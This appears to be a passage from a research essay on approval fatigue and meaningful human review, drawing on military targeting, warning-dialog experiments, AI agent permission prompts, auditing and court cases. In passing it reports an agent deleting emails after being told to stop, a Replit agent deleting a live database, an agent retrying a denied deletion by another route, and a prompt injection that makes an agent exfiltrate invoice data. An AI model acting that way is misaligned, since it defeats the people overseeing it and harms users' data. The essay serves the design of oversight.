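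Officers approving targets in Gaza worked in conditions that favor habituation. They repeated the same short check dozens of times a day, and one told Abraham that it did not matter if a strike fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. Some officers may have stopped noticing even the few details they were supposed to check. If so, they would have begun to approve women as targets when Lavender had marked them by mistake, but no published figures show whether this happened.

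In Gaza, about one entry in ten was wrong, according to the officers, and B. said the army knew this in advance. An officer who approved 50 people in a day could expect about five of those approvals to be mistakes, so the rarity of errors would not explain why officers missed them.

### The case for command policy

The strongest evidence that officers were following a policy is that the army gave them permission to skip the full check. According to Abraham's sources, the army decided this at a particular time, after a sample that commanders considered good enough. Attention that fades with repetition should instead decline gradually, and by different amounts in different people.

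The amount of checking also depended on the target's rank. One officer said it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander, but not a junior militant. The army likewise reserved its damage assessments for senior targets. Habituation might make reviewers less attentive to a familiar kind of entry, but it would not produce an official distinction between ranks.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the 20-second checks either. Even 60 of them would take only 20 minutes of a shift. Officers had other work, such as estimating civilian harm, but B. could probably have spent longer on each person if the army had wanted it.

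According to one officer, the army was willing to tolerate mistakes and civilian deaths because investigating every junior suspect would have taken staff and time. This resembles Herley's argument about the time it takes to read warnings, except that here the people who saved time were not the ones harmed by the mistakes.

Some officers also defended the system on its merits. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* quotes an English version in which one officer, B., expressed "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". In Abraham's account, B. was comparing it with a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s preference for the machine was reasoned, whether or not it was a good one.

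Experts interviewed for a follow-up article in +972 Magazine also blamed human decisions. One of them, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, stressed how people were using the technology. According to the article, the army had loosened its criteria for bombing people at home and raised the number of civilians it was prepared to kill. Even an attentive officer applying those criteria would have approved strikes that the army would earlier have refused.

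The testimony supports command policy much better than habituation as the main cause in Gaza. This conclusion depends on the officers' accounts being accurate, and they had a motive to emphasize their orders because doing so shifts some of the blame to their superiors. For the American forces in Iran, there is too little public evidence about the rules or the reviewers to choose between the two explanations.

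### What experiments and logs could add

Researchers have run experiments on military decisions made with machine advice, including 2024 studies by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn. These experiments measure automation bias over a few trials, so even a strong effect would not show how carefully an officer checks the 300th target.

An army's own records could better show whether orders or habituation shortened the checks. If commanders ordered a shorter check, the time per target should drop on the day the order took effect and then stay roughly level. If officers became habituated, it should fall gradually during a shift and partly recover after a rest. Officers also get faster with practice, so investigators would also need to look at the errors officers caught.

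### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If officers have stopped noticing what is on the screen, an army could limit how many targets each person reviews, rotate staff or change how the entries look. These measures would not have helped B. much, because B. had orders to check only that the target was male.

Commanders have to change what they ask of officers to fix a policy of minimal review. They could require officers to examine the evidence, give them information from sources other than the system that nominated the target, and stop pressing for a daily number of targets. They would also need to let officers reject targets without punishing them for the delay.

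Commanders can change such policies quickly. Abraham reports that the Israeli army later stopped mass-producing low-ranking targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure, and that the destruction of most houses in Gaza had also made the tracking programs less useful. In May 2026, Cooper told American commanders in a memo that protecting civilian life was paramount, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Such a message makes reviews more careful only if reviewers also get more time or fewer targets.

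Proper review in Gaza would have taken a lot of labor, but it was possible. If a full check took an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have examined all 37,000 people in 37 days. Each analyst would have reviewed ten people a day instead of dozens. Habituation might then have become a problem, because inattention could have weakened these fuller checks.

Armies could also restore the checks that follow a strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He is less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides than with whether anyone checks the result. Without that check, officers get the same report that the building was hit whether they read every proposal or just approve them all.

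Manson and Inside Story disagree about the responsibility of the people who build the software. Manson argues that blaming policy choices lets designers and users avoid responsibility. Inside Story replies that policy and design are not separate, because people choose the settings of these systems. For example, Lavender's threshold was a number in a program, and by lowering it the army decided that more people could be killed.

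## Which prompt designs keep people reading?

People are more likely to notice what a prompt says if they have to do something with its text, such as retype it, than if the text is only shown in a brighter colour. But this takes extra time on every harmless prompt, and people who have read a prompt may still approve a bad action. For AI agents, showing fewer prompts and explaining what each action will do seems more promising.

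### Testing attention with a changed message

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, describe an online experiment that 872 people completed. Participants had five minutes to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could. During a training phase, only the "yes" button worked, and a status line showed an irrelevant count of the dialogs they had dismissed. The researchers then switched on the "no" button and replaced the count with an instruction to press "no" to finish early. They measured how many people did so the first time the new message appeared.

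With a plain dialog, 14% did. Half of this group had dismissed 54 or more dialogs by the time the new message appeared, and they were typically spending about a second on each, down from ten seconds on the first. Another group saw the new message after only 22 dialogs and did no better, at 13%.

Yellow text on a black background, a style borrowed from physical warning signs, raised the figure only to 15%. Designs that blocked the "yes" button for a while raised it to between 43% and 73%. Some made people wait for an animation to finish. One made them swipe the mouse across the status line, and the most successful made them retype that line.

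These slower designs had an advantage, because most groups trained for 150 seconds and people with slower dialogs saw fewer of them. The typical person who had to retype the line had seen only six. The slower designs might have worked better from the start and still lost their effect with repetition.

### Which designs survived repetition

In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues settled this the following year by also changing the message after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs. The table shows how many people in each group of about 100 noticed the change at once. The counts come from Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014).

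| Design | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds | Typical time on the 20th dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 s |
| Yellow on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% | 1.0 s |
| Highlight and delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 s |
| Gradually revealed text | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% | 7.0 s |
| Swiping | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 s |
| Retyping | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 s |

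More than half of the people who would have noticed the message after one plain dialog missed it after twenty. The paper describes this as a threefold decrease in the proportion who noticed, but it was the odds that fell threefold. Colour made no measurable difference. The two designs with a delay started well and still beat the plain dialog after twenty, but they declined similarly. People can spend the delay looking at the button instead of reading the message.

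Swiping and retyping showed no decline. Having to act on the text seems to interrupt the habit of clicking. Vance and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance each time also slows the loss of attention, though this does not require the person to act on the text.

Retyping even became more effective with repetition. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people grew tired of typing and became more eager to find a way to avoid it, which the new message offered. A developer who tires of retyping can instead avoid it by turning the prompts off.

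### A replication with money at stake

Swiping may resist the effects of repetition less well than these results suggest. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replication* (2019) and found that the share of people who noticed the message with the swiping design fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after twenty. With the plain dialog, it fell from 28% to 15%, so swiping still more than doubled the share who noticed after twenty dialogs.

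Busse and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 1,236 people to find out whether they would read more carefully if mistakes cost them something. Each dialog stood in front of a short message. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted an unknown message. (Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone the full bonus.)

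The prospect of losing money reduced the share of wrong choices by about 12 percentage points with the smaller bonus and 14 with the larger one. This supports Herley's argument that people put more effort into security when they bear the loss. It also suggests that experiments without stakes, including Anthropic's test of Claude Code, may make people look more careless than they are at work.

In the same experiment, a long training phase raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points with the plain dialog but by about one point with swiping. The researchers had also made unknown messages rarer for people with more training, to keep the messages' frequency roughly constant throughout the task. Rarity, rather than habituation, could therefore explain some of the increase.

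### What the extra seconds buy

By the twentieth dialog, swiping took about 3 seconds longer than clicking through the plain version, and retyping took about 12 seconds longer. Someone who answers 100 harmless prompts a day would spend about 4.5 extra minutes a day swiping or about 20 extra minutes retyping.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often requests are bad. Suppose that time costs $60 an hour, a bad approval costs $600, and the gains after twenty dialogs carry over to agents. Swiping is then worthwhile if more than about 1 request in 4,500 is bad. Retyping takes another 9 seconds compared with swiping, which is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 1,300 is bad. These figures make both designs look better than they are, because the experiment's message told people which button to press and a dangerous command does not.

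In an earlier experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to review online games. One game's website displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft software. Some people saw the publisher's name as "Microsoft", and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". With the plain dialog, the misspelling had almost no effect, as 63% of people installed the software from "Microsoft" and 61% installed it from "Miicr0s0ft".

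When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the suspicious software and 60% installed the other version. But of the 31 people who installed the suspicious software after retyping the name, 23 could later pick out the misspelled name from a list, so they had read it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe. A developer might similarly approve an odd command, assuming that a sandbox or an automatic reviewer would stop anything dangerous.

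Longer delays may discourage people from approving harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. In another experiment, the researchers tested a dialog that asked for access to files on the person's computer. Increasing the delay from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19% and of the harmless request from 36% to 24%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but there was no sign that the extra five seconds helped people tell the two requests apart.

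### Making the person supply information

*Number matching* prevents people from approving a login with an inattentive click. When someone logs in on a computer, it shows a number that they have to enter in an app on their phone. This counters attackers who have someone's password and keep sending approval requests in the hope that the account owner will accept one. The owner cannot see the number on the attacker's screen, so they cannot approve the request just to make it go away.

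With number matching, not having the number is a clue that something is wrong. Retyping a line from the prompt provides no such clue, because the prompt contains everything the person needs. They can copy a filename without considering whether the file matters.

An agent's prompt could use the same idea by asking for something the person could know only by looking at the action's effects. Before running `git clean -fdx`, for example, the developer might have to open a list of the files it would delete and enter how many there are. In the opening example, the developer's notes would at least have appeared in that list before being deleted. But entering a random code shown beside the command would only prove that the developer could copy it.

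This would be too slow for `git status` and dozens of other harmless commands. It also would not help a developer who had the list open but looked only at the total.

### Fewer prompts and the cost of a wrong filter

Designers can reserve the slower prompts for important decisions if they remove most of the others. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues recommend first changing the system so that fewer actions can do harm, for example by running unsafe code in a sandbox. They would keep a prompt where reasonable people would make different choices, or where the user has information the system lacks, such as that a friend runs a particular wireless network.

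Bravo-Lillo notes that operating systems already limit installation prompts by allowing well-known software and blocking software known to be harmful, so users only have to judge the less common programs. Firefox reduced its certificate warnings by remembering users' exceptions. With coding agents, sandboxing has the largest effect, since OpenAI's sandbox handled about 93% of a sample of actions without anyone's approval.

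If a filter lets a bad action through without a prompt, the person has no chance to catch it. If the filter shows the person a share *f* of the bad actions, and the person refuses a share *c* of those, they catch a share *f* × *c* of all bad actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad. A developer who sees a prompt for every action catches 2 of the bad ones. A good filter shows the developer only 50 prompts, including 9 for bad actions. If the developer reads these more carefully and catches 60% of the bad actions shown, that is 5 or 6. A worse filter might show only 3 of the bad actions, and at the same 60% rate the developer would catch about 2, no better than before. If one of the 7 hidden actions deleted a customer database, the developer would have been better off seeing all 1,000 prompts.

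Even a perfect filter might not make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, filtering out eight harmless prompts from the 18 did not lead people to block more overreach. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not show what would happen with hundreds. But it counts against the assumption that people automatically examine each prompt more closely when there are fewer.

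Real filters also make mistakes. Yan built one that reads the description of each tool an agent can use and sorts the tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting data. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately difficult, it matched human judges on the main type of action for 90% and on the full list of actions for only 69%. It also had to rely on the descriptions, which a malicious developer could falsify.

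Rules written by a language model can have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a system that generated only about 71% of the safety rules it needed. They also describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a development task because of an overly permissive sandbox.

Designers can lower this risk by filtering prompts based on the worst an action could do, rather than how often similar actions are harmless. Such a filter would have kept the prompt Windows 7 users wanted to see before a program could turn off User Account Control.

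### Approving a consequence

A prompt can also tell the person what an action will do. Instead of showing `git clean -fdx`, it might say: "Permanently deletes 212 files, including your notes. Git cannot restore them." *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on practitioners' answers to recommend prompts that make consequences and reversibility clearer. Knowing that an action is permanent helps people decide which prompts to spend time on.

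Specific wording seems to help. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes a study in which people ignored vague warnings that a website might harm their computer, but paid attention when the warning said the site would try to steal their bank details. The wording also needs to be short. In an experiment with 1,264 people, Bravo-Lillo found that adding text to an installation dialog, up to a point, led more people to install suspicious software, as did moving the security advice to the end.

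Some consequences depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

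The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
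| The same information, organized around a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the log to the consequence statement may be due to chance. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement did save time, since people no longer had to work out how the earlier steps were connected.

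The statement made no visible difference when the danger depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The statements also have to be correct. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent does, instead of relying on the agent's own account, and tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of violations in a separate test. A person would get no warning about the other 11%, and a reassuring statement could make them less suspicious than a bare command would. The system must also recheck the action after approval, in case the agent has changed the file or the recipient.

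The study cannot show whether these prompts resist approval fatigue, because 12 decisions are too few and half of the requests were unsafe. At 33 seconds each, 40 such prompts would take 22 minutes, so they would be practical only if the system had already removed most of the other prompts.

### Approving a plan

Asking people to approve a plan before the agent starts can replace many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to engage with them. But a user who approves a plan to "remove leftover files" can't tell which files the agent will treat as leftover, and the agent may not be able to determine that until it has looked.

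Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite research that found that involving people in the planning did not help them judge how far to trust the result. They also studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and whose users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve any irreversible action.

In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent logged that it had put three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the participant could find it only by checking the cart.

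The researchers then showed 12 more people the agent's work in different formats. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible plan may create the same false confidence by persuading users that the individual steps will be sensible too.

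For a third study, also with 12 people, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had used the original display. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few participants. The participants were also checking finished answers rather than approving actions, but a clear permission prompt could mislead people in the same way.

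### Checkpoints within a task

Users can also check the work at several points along the way. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints within a task to a single confirmation at the end. That preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, but checkpoints help when an early error spoils everything that follows. If an agent goes wrong at a random moment in an hour-long task, a check at the end comes an average of 30 minutes after the error. Checking every 15 minutes cuts the average delay to 7.5 minutes, provided the user spots the error at the next check.

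Evenly spaced checks do not prevent permanent damage, since the agent could delete files a minute after the first check. The system has to stop the agent just before the first step it cannot undo, and enforce that stop itself rather than rely on the agent to follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after being told to stop.

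Refusing a step should also affect what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder with `rm` may try again with a Python script, and the user has to recognize the same action in a new form.

### Adding a second signature

An organization can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, but the second approval adds little if neither person is reading. If each person independently catches a share *c* of bad requests, together they catch 1 − (1 − *c*)². Two people who each catch 60% would together catch 84%, while two who each catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would catch only about 25%.

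Even these figures are optimistic, because two people who see the same misleading prompt tend to make the same mistake. Similarly, Anthropic's testers rarely caught what its automatic reviewer missed. Each person may also take less care because they expect the other to check. An organization can reduce this problem by hiding the first person's decision from the second and giving the second person a different source of information, such as a list of the affected files instead of the agent's description.

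Requiring a second person's approval takes up that person's time and makes the developer wait until they are available. That may be reasonable before deleting a live database, but developers who needed a colleague's approval for every command would soon look for a way around it.

### Which remedies would suit weapons?

The swiping, retyping and delay designs slow down only the risky choice. People can always refuse immediately, which is usually safe. An air-defence crew has no choice that is always safe, because holding fire may let a missile through. Retyping a line took people about 13 seconds even after practice, so a crew facing ten missiles in a minute would have time to approve only four shots.

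Crews would benefit more from better information that adds no extra step. Before the Tornado shooting, a display could have shown that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of its identification modes, which made the aircraft's failure to reply weaker evidence that it was hostile. Before the F/A-18 shooting, a display could have shown that moving a launcher to "ready" would fire it immediately. Such displays depend on the system detecting its own faults. The crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment was failing, and a display that wrongly showed it as working would have made their mistake more likely.

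Commanders can make some decisions before an attack, when there is time to think. They might allow automatic fire only in areas where no friendly aircraft are flying, and require a person's approval elsewhere. This is a form of plan approval, and it fails if the aircraft move and nobody updates the plan. A crew that has to fire quickly could also check the target again while the missile is in flight, and abort it if necessary.

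Requiring a second person to approve each shot is much harder, as the Air Force's permission rule for Patriot missiles showed in 2003. Two people in the same control station could respond faster, but if the display showed the wrong symbol, both would probably be looking at it.

Officers who approve names on a target list usually have more time, so slower designs are practical there. Retyping a suspect's name would add several seconds to a 20-second check, but it would only make the officer read the name. Requiring evidence from a source other than the system that nominated the target would be more useful. This would work like number matching, which requires a number from another screen. A second officer could then review that evidence without seeing the first officer's decision. Neither step would achieve much under commanders who wanted 20-second checks, because officers would learn to enter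 whatever the system accepted.

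## How can an auditor tell a considered approval from an empty one?

An auditor can sometimes prove from approval records that nobody examined a request, for example if the reviewer answered faster than anyone can read, but can rarely prove from them that somebody did. The most direct test is to insert bad requests and count how many the reviewer refuses, but a reliable result takes many tests, and frequent testing changes how people behave. Courts and regulators have instead looked at whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

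### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose 1,000 requests include 30 that a person should refuse. One reviewer reads everything and refuses only those 30. Another reads nothing but refuses every 33rd request to look diligent, which catches about one of the 30. Both approve 97% of requests, the same share as Claude Code's users do.

If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses by mistake, then

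approval rate = 1 − *b* × *c* − (1 − *b*) × *f*

The approval rate depends on how many requests are harmful, how often reviewers refuse harmful requests, and how often they refuse harmless ones, so an auditor can't tell from the rate alone how carefully reviewers are checking. Requiring a minimum number of refusals would not help, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless requests.

The same problem affects automatic reviewers. Anthropic reports that its reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is effective. But a reviewer that blocked only harmless actions could produce the same figure.

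### What activity logs can show

The time a person takes to decide can expose an empty approval. At four words a second, a 60-word prompt takes 15 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in one second has not read all of it, though they may have recognized a harmless command at a glance. A long decision time proves less, because the prompt may have stayed on the screen while the person did something else. An organization can also raise its average decision time by disabling the "allow" button for ten seconds. And a person can spend the time on a trivial check, like the officer who took 20 seconds over each Lavender target.

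Logs often measure response time from when a request arrives, which mixes reading time with waiting time. The GitHub reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues took longer to respond as they gained experience, yet wrote fewer comments. Response time was also barely correlated with approval: the average correlation was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

Software can also record whether the person opened the details of a request. Someone who approves the deletion of 212 files without opening the list has not checked which files they are. But people can learn to open and close the list as automatically as they click "allow", and a program that expands the list by default will record that everyone opened it.

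A fall in refusals during a session may mean that the reviewer's attention is fading or that the agent is making better requests. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many requests in a row. How suspicious a long run is depends on what share of requests are bad. If 3% are bad, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 100 in a row. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance is about 90%, so flagging such runs would mostly catch reviewers who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers who know about the flag can avoid it by occasionally refusing a request arbitrarily.

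### Second reviewers and later harm

An auditor can ask a second person to judge the same requests, but two people can agree without reading anything. If each approves 97% of requests at random, they will agree about 94% of the time, and if both approve everything, they will always agree. Their agreement is informative only if it is well above chance and each person judges independently, using different information.

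Even a thorough second review of a random sample can miss bad approvals. If 1 approval in 1,000 is bad, an auditor who carefully re-examines 300 random approvals has about a 74% chance of finding no bad ones. Auditors will find more by concentrating on actions that could do serious damage.

Later harm is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed an action, even though it is the closest measure to what approval is meant to prevent. A careful reviewer may approve a harmful action because the prompt hid the danger, and a careless reviewer may approve actions that happen to cause no harm. Some harm, such as a leaked password, may never be discovered. An organization can also keep its count of harm low by not checking for it, as the Israeli army reportedly did after strikes on low-ranking suspects.

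### Testing airport screeners with fictional threats

Seeded test prompts avoid many of these problems because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Airports have long tested baggage screeners the same way. In *threat image projection*, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button. If the software inserted the object, it notifies the screener and records a catch. If not, staff treat the object as a possible real threat and search the bag. When a screener misses an inserted object, the software reveals it and records a miss.

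This procedure gives screeners feedback that people who approve an agent's actions rarely get. A seeded test prompt can do the same for a developer by revealing a mistake immediately. It also lets the developer refuse before learning whether the danger was real. A developer who could recognize tests in advance might be careful only with those.

Screeners can sometimes recognize a fictional threat because the software has used the picture before, or because the object looks artificial inside the bag. Test prompts can have similar flaws. A command to erase the whole computer would stand out during a task to change the colour of a button. A more realistic test might change the folder in a delete command the agent was about to run.

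Automatic reviewers can also learn to pass a test without learning to review well. To guard against this, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its reviewer, improved the reviewer using some of the successful attacks, and let Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the attacks shared with Anthropic and those it had not seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

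A reviewer can score well without reading by refusing many requests. Someone who refuses 60% of requests at random will catch about 60% of the tests, so an auditor also has to count how many harmless requests the person refuses. An organization can also inflate its results by choosing obvious tests. A reviewer who catches commands that erase a computer may still miss commands like `npm run analyze`, where the danger is in a script that the command runs.

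To find out why people approve dangerous actions, auditors could insert test prompts, some with the danger visible in the command and others with the danger visible only in a linked file. If people catch the first kind but not the second, they are reading the prompts but not following the links, and a better prompt might help. If the catch rate for both falls during a session, fading attention is a more likely cause.

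### How many tests are enough?

A few tests are not enough to estimate one person's catch rate precisely. If a developer catches one test in ten, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% exact confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. At a true rate of 0.3%, the developer would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching at least one of the ten tests, and at 45% they would have about the same chance of catching no more than one. The developer could therefore be catching almost none of the bad requests or nearly half of them.

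| Tests caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

Measuring approval fatigue takes even more tests, because the auditor has to compare two catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the change Anthropic reported, an auditor would need about 106 tests early in a session and another 106 late in one. Giving one developer that many tests could take months. Spreading them across a team is faster, but it measures the team's average and does not identify who has stopped reading.

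More frequent tests give an auditor an answer sooner, but they also make bad requests more common, and people catch a larger share of bad requests when there are more of them. Suppose 1 real request in 1,000 is bad and an auditor adds one bad test request for every 50 real requests. The share of requests that are bad then rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and 20 of every 21 bad requests are tests.

With the tests added, refusing makes sense on much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where a wrong refusal cost $2 and a wrong approval cost $600, refusing was justified only if a clue was at least about 3.3 times as common in bad requests as in harmless ones. The tests lower that threshold to about 0.16 times as common, if failing a test costs the reviewer as much as approving a real danger. The auditor would therefore measure a higher catch rate than the rate without tests, and it might fall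 again once the auditor left.

An auditor can reduce this effect by testing rarely, but the results take longer. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day, 100 tests take about 50 working days at one test per 50 prompts, and about 1,000 working days at one test per 1,000 prompts. Testing many people once each, as Anthropic did, avoids the delay.

An organization could also run frequent tests permanently, as airports do. The tests would help keep people alert as well as measure their attention. The catch rate on tests would also apply to real dangers, as long as people could not tell the two apart. But each test interrupts someone's work, and developers who resent being tested have another reason to turn the prompts off.

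### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on refusals to pay for medical care. A system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checked whether each patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the treatment. It sent mismatches to the doctors, who signed the denials in batches. Company documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

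Even without the 1.2-second figure, an auditor can use the number of denials to calculate the most time each claim could have received. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If the doctor had spent eight hours every weekday on nothing but these claims, each would have received less than ten seconds. Adding a delay or opening files automatically could not raise that limit. At 1.2 seconds each, all 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours.

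Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said making doctors review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. These accounts suggest that the company designed the process to need little attention, but not that the doctors' attention faded with repetition.

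One patient's appeal also shows the limits of a second review. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent doctor looked at the medical record and decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 denials are wrong, and 5% of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win. Cigna would reverse 500 decisions and could report that 99.5% of its denials had stood, even though 10% were wrong.

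Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete," denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it had used the process for common, low-cost tests and treatments. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. According to Cigna, medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim.

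A computer can decide coverage when it depends only on whether two codes match, and a doctor's review adds little. But if something in the patient's record could change the decision, as it did for van Terheyden, a doctor who sees only the codes cannot review the claim properly, no matter how long they spend on it.

The lawsuit, which patients brought in California in 2023, has not yet established what the doctors did. Some of the patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's argument that PxDx met this requirement. The judge found that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because a court assumes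 at that stage that the patients' allegations are true, the judge did not find that the doctors had merely pushed a button.

The same order dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and every claim brought by three of the six patients. The other three could still pursue their claim that Cigna had failed in its duty to them, and two of them could also pursue a claim under California law. By 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), only two named patients remained. The court had not decided whether they could represent others whose insurance claims Cigna had denied. Under the proposed schedule, the two sides would argue that question in writing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

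### Uber's review team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question in April 2023. Uber had permanently closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said members of its risk team in Krakow, Poland, had investigated each case. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

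It was up to Uber to show the court that the reviewers had done something meaningful, and its evidence fell short. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing. The court found no case in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

These are better tests than a click or a minimum reading time, but a company can fake some of them. It could hire qualified staff and have them phone every driver, then follow the software's recommendation regardless. A seeded test would be harder to fake. An auditor could give the team the files of honest drivers with false fraud warnings attached and count how many drivers it cleared.

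The ruling overturned a lower court's decision that had favoured Uber on this point, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the information they had requested about how it made the decisions, which was narrower than a finding of unfair dismissal. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

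In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over other account closures and suspensions between 2018 and 2022. These included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent closures for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It said it had never automated permanent closures, in a statement to Sterling for *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

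The fine concerns decisions that the regulator said nobody reviewed, while the 2023 ruling concerns decisions that somebody reviewed only in name. Together, they suggest that a company cannot escape European rules on automated decisions merely by having a person click "approve".

### What the rules require

Laws and official statements hold the person who approves to different standards. The table covers the case of a person who has the power to refuse but clicks "approve" without looking.

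| Rule or statement | What it asks for | Would an empty click satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement, if a decision is not to count as fully automated | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Not alone, but a well-designed system could comply while its user clicks without looking |
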